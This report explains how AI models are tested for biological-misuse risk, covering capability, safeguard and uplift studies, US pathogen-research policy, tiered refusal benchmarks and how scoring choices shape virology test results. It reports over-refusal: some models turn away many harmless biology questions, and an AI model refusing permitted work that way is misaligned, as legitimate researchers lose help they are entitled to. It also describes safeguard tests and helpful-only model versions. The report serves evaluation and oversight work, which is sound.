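# Biosecurity evaluation standards for AI models: high-consequence capabilities, thresholds and international requirements

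## What does a biosecurity evaluation of an AI model measure?

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model could make large-scale biological harm easier to cause, or whether the controls around the model would prevent that. Most evaluators are concerned with pandemics, whether started deliberately or by accident. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model and publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card. Governments, universities and specialist non-profits also run their own tests. Evaluations range from computer-marked quizzes to laboratory trials with volunteers, so readers need to know which kind produced a result before they can interpret it.

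Part of the difficulty is that much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to help or to harm. A forecast of how a virus will evolve helps health agencies prepare a vaccine, but it might also help someone defeat one. Scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, as Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, and only a few limited areas raise serious concern. However, many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

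A model that can work out why an experiment failed could help both a doctoral student and someone who intends harm, and testing for that skill doesn't show which of them will use it. Pannu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to start with high-consequence capabilities, meaning model abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm to the public, above all a pandemic. Testing schemes usually name particular dual-use abilities to check before a model is released, called "capabilities of concern".

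### Wider access and a higher ceiling

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from broad data and can do many tasks, including some in biology. A biological AI model learns largely from biological data, such as genetic sequences or protein structures. Many biological models cannot hold a conversation. For example, a scientist might supply a target protein, and the model returns a design for a molecule that should bind to it.

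Sandbrink (2023) argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models and biological design tools raise different concerns. Language models could let more people do what only specialists can do today, while biological design tools extend what skilled people can achieve. Sandbrink worried most about both spreading without safeguards, because more people would then have those greater capabilities.

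Much of this was speculation in 2023, but the evidence has since changed. In early 2025, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, described an experiment in which a biological model had generated a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also blurring, because AI agents built on language models can now operate specialist biological tools for a user who types requests in plain English. How much this helps a novice is unclear, since few researchers have studied it.

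The two kinds also come from different places, and this affects who tests them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024, the vast majority of them produced by universities. Only 2.3% of the models came with a report of any risk-related evaluation, and 68% of that group were frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. That leaves about nine other models with a reported evaluation.

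### Capability, safeguards and uplift

Evaluators can examine what a model can do, whether its controls work, or what people accomplish with its help. The security non-profit NTI draws this distinction in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, its August 2026 outline of a group it convenes with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

A capability evaluation measures performance on specified tasks. Testers may examine the bare model or a configured system, which is the model with its instructions, settings, software tools and filters. They compare the score with a baseline, which is the performance of a group of people or another machine. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting problems in virology.

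A high score is fairly good evidence of an ability, but a low score is harder to interpret because the test may have missed the ability, or the testers may have put too little work into elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. NTI notes that even changing the reasoning-effort setting from "max" to "high" can change a score, and testers do not always report the setting. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, a non-profit that builds such tests, treats scores as typically a lower bound on capability, because a motivated user with time to spare may get more out of a model than a standard test run does.

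A safeguard evaluation tests whether controls prevent or limit harmful assistance. Testers leave the system's protections on and send it requests that it should decline. They should also send harmless requests, since a system that refused everything would look safe but be useless to biologists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes such a test with 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144 for anybody. Across 52 models, the refusal rate on the two restricted sets ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly every model answered almost all of the harmless prompts, and the lowest score on that set was 75%.

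Safeguard results can also go out of date even if the model's knowledge of biology hasn't changed. While SecureBio was finishing the work, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% in three months because Google had begun to block requests at the point where outside software connects to the model. A company may also sell the same model with different protections to different customers, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate finding for each major deployment configuration. A refusal in any configuration does not show that the model is unable to do what was asked.

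An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without access to AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the comparison group matters as much as the model. Researchers typically assign volunteers at random, give one group the AI and the other the internet alone, and count how many in each group complete a task. Random assignment lets them attribute the difference to the AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) remark that "uplift" is something of a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. They interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies in biology and other fields. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000.

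Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out dangerous biological procedures, because laws and treaties may forbid it and the results could create an information hazard, a risk of harm from publishing true information. Instead, they often use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. An uplift finding therefore applies to the people tested, the proxy task and the version of the model they used. Extending it to other people, tasks or models requires further argument.

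### Benchmarks, red teams and controlled studies

Companies tend to label a test by its method, which can hide what the test was about. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, published a classification that separates a test's method from its subject and lists three main methods.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
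| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule | A score for each model | A comparison of models on those tasks |
| Red-team exercise | People, usually experts, who probe a system as an adversary would and adapt as they go | Examples of harmful help they obtained, or a record of failed attempts | A claim that an ability or a weakness exists; failed attempts are weaker evidence that it does not |
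| Controlled study | Two groups of people and a task, with AI access for one group only | The difference between the groups' results | A claim that the AI caused the difference, for those people and that task |

BioTIER is a benchmark used to evaluate safeguards. A similar benchmark, run before the developer adds any protections, would be a capability evaluation. Red teams may also look for either hidden abilities or weaknesses in the controls. Only the controlled study has a settled purpose, since it is the usual way to measure uplift.

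The other half of the Frontier Model Forum classification sorts tests into four domains: scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automated processes. A test can fall into more than one. Two developers may both announce results on "a biology benchmark" when one has tested its model's knowledge of textbook facts and the other has tested whether an agent can carry out research on its own. The Forum's members drew up these categories for language models and expected to need more as the technology developed.

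Benchmarks dominate largely because they cost less. SecureBio estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to trust costs millions. Evaluators can also rerun a benchmark on every new model for a fraction of the original price. But a benchmark becomes saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) described many biology tests as pretty much saturated already. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones. Unlike benchmarks, red-team exercises involve people working with a model, but Paskov and colleagues observe that they often lack the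 controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate.

### One model, three answers

A hypothetical example shows how much the findings can differ. For its final exam, a cookery school requires students to make a soufflé at home without help. The school also runs an AI assistant for its students, which it has instructed to refuse all help with soufflés until the exam is over.

The school first removes the block and asks the assistant 100 soufflé questions. The assistant gets 88 right, while the school's own pastry teachers average 70. Next the school restores the block and sends 200 requests for help from candidates' accounts, and the assistant declines 194. Finally the school recruits 60 beginners and randomly assigns half to use the unblocked assistant and half to use cookbooks and the internet. Nine soufflés rise in the first group and eight in the second, because most beginners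 fail at folding in the egg whites, and reading better advice does not improve their technique.

The assistant outperforms professionals, almost never helps a candidate, and is of little use to beginners. These findings can all be true at once, but each is narrower than it sounds. The 194 refusals don't show what would happen on another website that offers the same model without the block. The trial had only thirty people in each group, and about a quarter of the comparison group succeeded, so it would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the assistant raised the success rate to about 60%. Experienced home cooks, who can already fold egg whites, might also have gained a great deal from advice that didn't help beginners.

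### From a finding to a risk

The school wanted to know how many candidates would cheat, and it still does not know. That number depends on how many want to, what equipment they have and whether an examiner would notice.

The score of 88 is compatible with different increases in the share of candidates who could cheat, even if equipment is the only other constraint considered. In this example, one candidate in ten has an oven, and owning one is unrelated to knowing how to make a soufflé. If nine in ten already know how, an assistant that teaches the rest raises the share who could cheat from 9% to 10%. If only one in ten know how and the assistant raises that to five in ten, the share goes from 1% to 5%.

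NTI states that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. To infer a change in risk, an evaluator needs a threat model, which describes who might act, in what setting and by what route harm would follow. The evaluator also needs evidence that the measured ability removes or weakens an obstacle on that route, or would make the outcome worse. When a lack of materials, practical skill or laboratory capacity is holding a person back, a higher score on a knowledge test may be very weak evidence of increased risk.

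The National Academies committee asked assessors to consider capability separately from intent, partly so that fear of misuse does not stifle ordinary research. Its threat framework has four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable its product would be as a weapon, what the actors would need, and how far others could mitigate the harm. A capability evaluation bears mainly on the first. The committee also contrasted biological designs with deepfakes, which can do damage as soon as someone posts them. A biological design does no damage until someone physically produces it, and even then it may not work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) accounts for this dependence in its ranking by weighing a capability together with how accessible it is and how severe the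 consequences could be, so the same capability can fall into different tiers in different contexts.

The tests could also underestimate the danger, because they generally examine one tool at a time, while a real user might combine several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether they overestimate or underestimate risk. Experts disagree about whether AI would mostly help novices or people who already have training.

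In SecureBio's view, only an actual attack or near miss would be stronger evidence than a good trial, and even then investigators might struggle to show that it would not have happened without AI. Developers have to decide whether to restrict a model before any such event, using indirect evidence and knowing that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models under stricter safeguards. Both said they had no definitive evidence that the models had crossed a threshold (a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, that triggers a named response), but they could not rule it out.

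## Which biological capabilities count as high-consequence?

Testing a model for dangerous biological abilities requires deciding which abilities are dangerous, and AI developers do not agree on this. Pannu and colleagues reviewed the field and found only a few published studies, most of them on language models. Those studies were based on different assumptions about which threats to guard against.

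In the draft paper *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) first proposed that evaluators take their categories from the existing oversight of dual-use research. The categories came from a policy the White House had issued less than three weeks before the draft appeared. Evaluators would test for capabilities, not for what a model knows about named pathogens. They would begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people, or to comparable events among animals and plants, and would finish testing before the developer releases the model.

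### Categories from the laboratory

Biologists and officials have spent some twenty years arguing about which categories of experiment deserve extra scrutiny. Pannu and colleagues think AI evaluators can use these categories, because developers build biological AI models to speed up laboratory work or replace parts of it with computation. If an experiment worried reviewers when it took a skilled team months of trial and error, they have at least as much reason to worry about a model that reaches the same result quickly and cheaply. Experts have also used the categories to judge which findings scientists should share publicly, and a model that answers questions raises the same issue.

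A review committee judges a particular project and knows who will run it, where and for what purpose, while an evaluator knows only what the model can do. The categories help evaluators decide what to look for, but most of the questions a committee would ask about people and premises have no counterpart in a model test.

Each category describes a result of research that, broadly, could make an agent more harmful, help it spread or infect new hosts, or weaken vaccines, treatments and tests. Pannu and colleagues matched each category with AI capabilities that might produce such a result. When they published, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, so the scheme was mostly a forecast.

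This approach dates to 2004, when a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee listed seven classes of experiment for review, each defined by what the experiment would achieve. In 2006 a second committee, led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, urged policymakers to recognise "the limitations inherent in any agent-specific threat list" and to ask what makes pathogens and toxins dangerous and how new technology could change those properties. The committee thought it futile to predict exactly how a terrorist or a hostile state would misuse biology. By 2018, when a third report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, appeared, biologists were increasingly using parts of one organism to give new traits to another, and an organism's name had become a less reliable guide to what it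 could do.

Federal policy moved more slowly. For years the government had one policy for dual-use research of concern, meaning research that someone could directly misapply to threaten the public, and another for work that could make pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic. The White House merged the two in May 2024. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern and still depended partly on a list of agents. Category 2 covered experiments that could increase any pathogen's pandemic potential and had the highest priority for oversight. Pannu and colleagues took their own order of priority from the merged policy.

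The new rules sent more studies to special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), although an earlier proposal would have gone further. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that he gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance. The drafters also dropped the phrase "gain of function", which was somewhat vague, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained.

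### What became of the 2024 policy

The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, according to COGR, an association of research universities. In the same week, President Trump signed an executive order that led to its replacement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, then suspended support for domestic projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, according to a notice on the University of Maine's research compliance page.

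The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026. It bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, reviving a phrase that the 2024 drafters had avoided. The ban covers any project that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Agencies may still fund "potential" cases once an independent body has confirmed that they fall outside the ban. Officials describe the change as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, but most of the seven outcomes are old and would be familiar to the 2004 committee.

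The new policy therefore takes the approach that Pannu and colleagues recommended but drops the ranking they had borrowed, since it has no separate top category for pandemic risks. Officials would count a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system as a significant consequence, but they would also count trade losses in an important farm commodity or an information hazard. The reasons for putting pandemics first don't depend on which policy is in force, but an evaluator who does so can no longer cite current federal rules in support.

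Federal policy on computational models also changed. In 2024 the White House's science office recommended overseeing models that could help someone design dangerous agents. The 2026 policy lets researchers build such models and design novel agents with them, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated a concern. The funding rules apply once someone proposes to make an agent designed this way. Until then, a group of officials will monitor AI developments. The administration chose this approach over a funding ban, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). AI evaluators can use the policy's terms, but the policy doesn't require anyone to test a model.

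How reviewers will interpret the definitions is still unknown. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, gives the earlier deadline. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy as upcoming, and the projects NIH had paused in 2025 remained on hold.

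### Lists, and what replaces them

A list is easy to apply. Airline passengers can check their bags against a list of banned items, and airport guards will usually reach the same answer. A rule against anything that could serve as a weapon would also cover objects that nobody had thought to list, but passengers and guards might disagree about whether it covers an object such as a walking stick.

Regulators still use lists to control physical materials, because suppliers and customs officers deal with particular, named organisms. Pannu and colleagues do not object to this use. The U.S. Government likewise kept its export controls and its rules on who may hold certain dangerous agents and toxins.

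Pannu and colleagues cite other biosecurity specialists who found pathogen lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. Lists fall behind as technology changes, and an official who has checked every name may stop looking for new dangers. The case against lists is stronger when testing an AI model, because the model might learn to react to the names alone. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *BioTIER*, the paper behind SecureBio's refusal benchmark, by writing prompts about many kinds of agent and some that identify none.

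It is harder to tell whether categories can be as clear as a list. The 2026 policy comes closest to testing this, because it drops the list for funding decisions, and early reactions are mixed at best. ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, promised "a single, clear standard" when it announced the policy. Lipsitch, who supports strict controls and had liked the 2024 version, thought the ways officials might apply the new one "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

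The line between a banned project and one that may go to review depends on whether the risk is "substantial", a word the policy never defines. The policy does explain that research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That definition is imprecise, but a committee could work with it. Lead scientists must attest in writing to where their own projects fall. If they fail to recognise and report banned research, they and their institutions could lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding.

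Loose wording has already disrupted research. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on a disease that spreads slowly and responds to treatment, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. They also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct link to a pathogen. These pauses followed from the 2025 executive order, which several experts had called vague and overly broad, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. The 2026 definitions may work better or worse than the order did.

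AI evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty. Under the research policy, every applicant has to interpret the same phrases. In a model test, a panel of experts interprets the category once, when they write the tasks and the scoring rule, and every model is then given the same tasks. Pannu and colleagues want standardised tests because evaluations without concrete measurements would be subjective and inconsistent. A capability category will probably never be as clear as a list, but a test built from it can come close. However, a fixed set of tasks is also a kind of list. It will become outdated, and a low score on it could then give false reassurance, so the experts have to keep replacing the tasks while keeping the category the same.

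### Why pandemics come first

Testing a model for every possible contribution to a biological accident or crime would take enormous effort. Pannu and colleagues prefer to "use a scalpel rather than an ax" and start with the most severe outcomes. They acknowledge that traditional laboratory safety practice gives more attention to smaller and more common accidents, but they put severe outcomes first because a transmissible agent goes on causing harm after the first release, and may strain hospitals and force governments into severe containment measures. A toxin, or a pathogen that doesn't pass between hosts, can hurt many people, but the damage is self-limited. They extend the argument to outbreaks among animals and plants. Zimmer and Mueller reported that specialists had also noticed this concern in the 2024 policy.

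Self-limited harm can still be very large, and testing only for pandemic abilities would miss a model that could help someone cause harm with a toxin. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to assess every category on their list, so its order matters mainly when time or money runs short. For example, an evaluator who can afford only one expensive study has to choose its subject.

Frequent accidents are a harder objection to the pandemic-first view. Suppose that minor laboratory accidents harm 1,000 people a year, and that each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a release that harms 10 million. The release would then also harm an average of 1,000 people a year. If its true chance is one in 1,000, it does ten times as much expected harm as the minor accidents, and if it is one in 100,000, it does a tenth as much. Nobody knows the real probability well enough to settle the dispute this way.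 A better argument for the pandemic-first view is that laboratories can learn from small accidents and correct their practice, but would learn from a pandemic only after it had harmed a great many people.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026) argues that AI risk assessors have focused too much on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI is likely to bring more people into advanced biology and speed up their work, and some of the newcomers will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with little capacity for safety. Most will mean no harm, but a model that would help a malicious user could also lead a careless one into an experiment they cannot contain.

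GovAI treats biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence rather than a replacement for biosecurity, and says that the defence still needs targeted measures against catastrophic cases. Pannu and colleagues are also concerned with accidents, which narrows their disagreement with GovAI. Their definition of high-consequence covers a laboratory leak that starts a pandemic but not an infection that stops with one technician.

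The two groups would spend their effort differently, though. The number of technicians who fall ill depends on training, equipment and containment. Model tests can't measure these, and regulators have other tools for them. For example, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft biosafety policy that would extend the agency's existing rules on engineered genetic material to all biohazards. One of GovAI's proposals does depend on capability tests, to identify models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. It would require biosafety certification, or a similar assurance, from anyone who wants access to those models.

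Severity also explains why Pannu and colleagues want testing finished before release. Until then, a developer can still add protections, limit the model to certain users or withhold it, ideally following a plan that set out in advance which results would trigger which responses. Academic groups, which produce most biological AI models, have strong incentives to publish their code and their model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Once other people have copied the weights, the group can no longer restrict the model, even if a later test gives a worrying result.

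Test results can also be reassuring. Pannu and colleagues regard measurement as neutral and point out that biosecurity specialists would learn a great deal from finding that the vast majority of biological AI models cannot meaningfully do anything on the list.

### Three tiers of content

A company that runs a chatbot must also choose which answers to withhold and from whom. A single cutoff between safe and dangerous content works badly, because blocking only the worst material gives everyone a good deal of dual-use detail, while blocking more denies that detail to scientists who need it for their work. Marshall and colleagues therefore sorted the BioTIER prompts into three tiers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and gain consensus.

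The Catastrophe Avoidance tier covers a narrow set of the highest-risk topics. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove this material from training data, with an exception for vetted researchers who check whether the removal worked. Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) covers material that scientists need but that has notable potential for misuse. Verified researchers would get answers about it only if their institutions oversee their work.

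Related Biology, the tier open to everyone, includes much ordinary science, but 10 of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the boundary, covering general or widely known information about risky subjects. Prompts on these themes help show whether a model can recognise dangerous content or merely avoids dangerous-sounding topics. The old agent lists are still used to tag prompts that involve officially regulated agents, so a company can withhold that material even from verified researchers.

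The US funding policy and the proposal from Pannu and colleagues also use graded levels, but they separate their top two by different criteria.

| Scheme | Top level | Middle level | Outside the restrictions | What separates the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Government | No federal funding | Funding only after independent review | Other domestic research, and most purely computational work | How likely a dangerous outcome is |
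| Pannu and colleagues | Capabilities to test first | Capabilities to test with lower priority | Capabilities outside the categories | Whether the result could start a pandemic |
| Marshall and colleagues | Refuse all ordinary users | Answer verified scientists | Answer everyone | Whether misuse could be catastrophic |

These differences can put the same work at different levels. A toxin study with a substantial risk of a banned outcome could lose its federal funding, while a model's ability to help with that study would be a second priority for testing.

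BioTIER also gives some idea of how over-broad restrictions affect legitimate users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts, more than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, refusing about 34 of 144 in a typical run. Its mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary between harmless and restricted prompts, so a student asking about basic molecular biology would encounter them less often than someone who works on virology or laboratory safety. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

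Even a small error rate leads a model to refuse many harmless questions, because they far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 biology questions are dangerous. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of the rest will turn away about 1,000 legitimate questions to block those ten. That may be justified if one of the ten could contribute to a pandemic, but not if the refusals only withhold material that any textbook contains.

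Developers can tighten a model's safeguards without causing many more mistakes on harmless prompts. When Google did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's BioTIER score on those prompts changed by at most about two percentage points.

Over-broad categories can do more lasting damage in the laboratory, where they can prevent research from being done. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the 2026 policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. The policy does allow the development of essential medical products, and reviewers are asked to weigh such benefits against the risks. But scientists often can't tell in advance which basic study will lead to a vaccine, so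 an exemption for medical products may not protect the basic research behind them.

Marshall and colleagues concede that their tiers rest on subjective judgement and that specialists may still disagree about edge cases. They would like developers to converge on one definition of dangerous content, but current models are far from that. Only 10 of the 398 restricted prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models they tested. Much of the gap comes from models with few protections of any kind, so it is weak evidence of whether their developers would classify the biology differently.

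The middle tier may be the hardest to put into practice. A company can confirm where a person works more easily than what they intend, and institutions differ in how closely they supervise their researchers. Other fields have systems for verifying users by affiliation, but according to Marshall and colleagues, nobody had systematically deployed one for AI biosecurity as of July 2026.

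## How is a capability turned into a repeatable test?

Two teams can test the same model for the same category of concern and get different scores. NTI describes an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure, so changing either can change the score, even without a new release from the developer. To make a test repeatable, evaluators have to decide in advance which capability they are testing, which tasks will represent it, how they will set up the model and elicit its best performance, how they will grade the answers, and whom they will compare it with.

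The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a useful example because several developers run it, though not all in the same way. SecureBio designed it to measure practical knowledge of virology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common publicly described tests and notes that the test's writers aimed for questions whose answers couldn't be found online.

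### From a category to a set of tasks

A repeatable test needs a more specific question than "Can the model help with virology?" In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to name the kind of actor they have in mind, the route to misuse and the model ability that would help. They also ask developers to decide before running the test which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability. Deciding in advance matters because a team that has already seen the score can usually find a reason to be comfortable with it.

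A test is valid if it measures the capability it is supposed to measure. Validity is hard to establish in biosecurity because evaluators rely on proxy tasks, and the more harmless the proxy, the more inference is needed to connect it to the dangerous capability. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI concedes that this ability isn't directly relevant to a threat, but thinks a more advanced version could be. That is plausible, but the score can't confirm it, and an evaluator who chose another proxy might reach a different conclusion about the same model.

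OpenAI has also retired a test partly because of doubts about its validity. OpenAI's model had to produce biological designs, which were scored against the predictions of an older, specialised AI model. A rising score could have meant that OpenAI's model was getting better at biology or just at reproducing the older model's mistakes. The replacement tests use measurements from real experiments.

Question format also affects scores. Multiple-choice options can contain cues that let a model pick the right answer without using any biology. Requiring written answers removes those cues, but McCaslin and colleagues note that some test designers have found models compensating for thin knowledge with fluent writing.

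Finally, evaluators may use only part of a test. The original VCT has 322 questions and the second version has 279, many of them with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a downloadable model from the company Reflection, covers the 107 questions in the second version that need no image. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a text-only subset of 101 questions. Leaving out questions that need images is reasonable when some of the models can't read them, but the result is a score on a different test. Reflection warns readers not to treat its figures as scores on the whole VCT.

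### Setting up the system

Developers produce many versions of a model before release, and an early one may be noticeably weaker than the one the public gets. They may also train a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests, so that testers can see what the model would do if someone defeated its safeguards. The helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On one of OpenAI's prediction tests, the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, while on another the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Training a model not to refuse can slightly damage its other abilities, so a team that tests only one version may understate what the model can do.

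The software around the model also affects the score. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, inside Codex, the company's software for coding agents. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* separately gives scores without Codex, including about 54% on the VCT, which allow a fairer comparison with other models tested on their own. Length limits can also affect the score. Reflection allowed each model about 65,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per call and gave no credit for a reply that reached the limit before giving an answer.

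Elicitation includes the wording of the instructions, the tools available and the number of attempts. On one set of ten computer-based biology tasks, Beam averaged 27.9% across its attempts and ranked eleventh of 13 models. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each task, Beam scored 51.6% and ranked fifth. The average describes the help a user would typically get, while the best-of-three score is closer to what a persistent user might get if they can tell which attempt was best. Evaluators who chose different scoring methods would therefore disagree about how Beam compares with other models.

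For its public dashboard, SecureBio runs models from nine companies, spanning more than three years, through one standard pipeline. Reflection instead used each model's recommended settings and its highest reasoning effort. Identical settings are better for some comparisons, because any difference in score then comes from the models. But they may suit one model and handicap another, so they are a poor basis for concluding that a model can't do something.

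In Reflection's tests, models had to answer in a template that contained a dollar sign, and some copied the dollar sign along with their answer. The testing software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection corrected this for every model before scoring. A team that hadn't noticed the error would have published lower scores for the same answers and might have concluded that those models knew less virology.

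### Marking the answers

In April 2025 OpenAI published VCT results for its new model, o3, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit. In that format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the harder format shows a clear improvement where the easier one suggests no change. The easier format may have reached its ceiling.

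Guessing is much less likely to succeed when a question asks whether each of several statements is true than when it asks for one answer from a list. Someone guessing at random has a one in four chance of picking the right answer from four options, but only a one in 16 chance of judging four statements correctly. With ten statements, the chance falls to one in 1,024.

All-or-nothing marking also magnifies small differences. Suppose every question had five statements and a model judged each one independently. A model that judged 81% of statements correctly would get 35% of questions fully right (0.81⁵), and one that judged 85% correctly would get 44%. A nine-point gap between two models' scores could therefore reflect only a four-point gap in how often they judge a statement correctly. A reader who doesn't know the marking rule can't tell how large the improvement was.

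A model's score also depends on how refusals are marked. In OpenAI's run of the VCT, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% with refusals marked wrong and 63.1% with refusals marked correct, which implies that it refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those questions out would give about 60%. On another OpenAI test, with 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the model scored 63% with refusals marked wrong and 90% with them marked correct, so the marking rule determines whether it beat the expert baseline of 80%.

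Each way of scoring refusals has a drawback. Marking them wrong lowers a model's score even when it could have answered correctly, and marking them correct gives an upper bound that may be far too high. Leaving them out means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens and outscored nearly every other model on the remainder, but those remaining questions may have been easier.

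Markers can also disagree about what counts as a refusal. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave much of the answer. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it didn't refuse.

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to mark written answers because human experts are slow and expensive. For one test, Reflection used three models as graders and took the majority verdict. All three were also among the 13 models being compared. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. A majority vote limits the effect of one biased grader, but comparing a sample of the marks with those of human experts would be a better safeguard.

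By 2026 the harder VCT format had become the usual one, and scores had risen well above those of o3. The other choices still vary:

| Model and date | Run by | Questions | Refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Original test, with images | None occurred | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Original test, with images | Marked wrong | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | SecureBio | Second version | Left out | 57.7% |
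| GLM-5.2, November 2026 | Reflection | Second version, text only | Marked wrong | 56.4% |
| Beam, November 2026 | Reflection | Second version, text only | Marked wrong | 52% |

GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored almost as high as one of OpenAI's most capable models, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GLM-5.2 answered only the text questions and the two teams treated refusals differently. These differences matter less when the models are compared with human experts. Every model in the table scored more than twice the experts' average.

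### Choosing the people to compare with

That 22.1% average comes from 36 virologists who answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. If each question had five statements, that score would correspond to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, so the experts knew a good deal more than it suggests.

Experts' scores also depend on the test conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them consult anything except AI models and colleagues. With a full day and colleagues to consult, as they would have at work, they would probably have scored higher, which would have made the same model's lead smaller.

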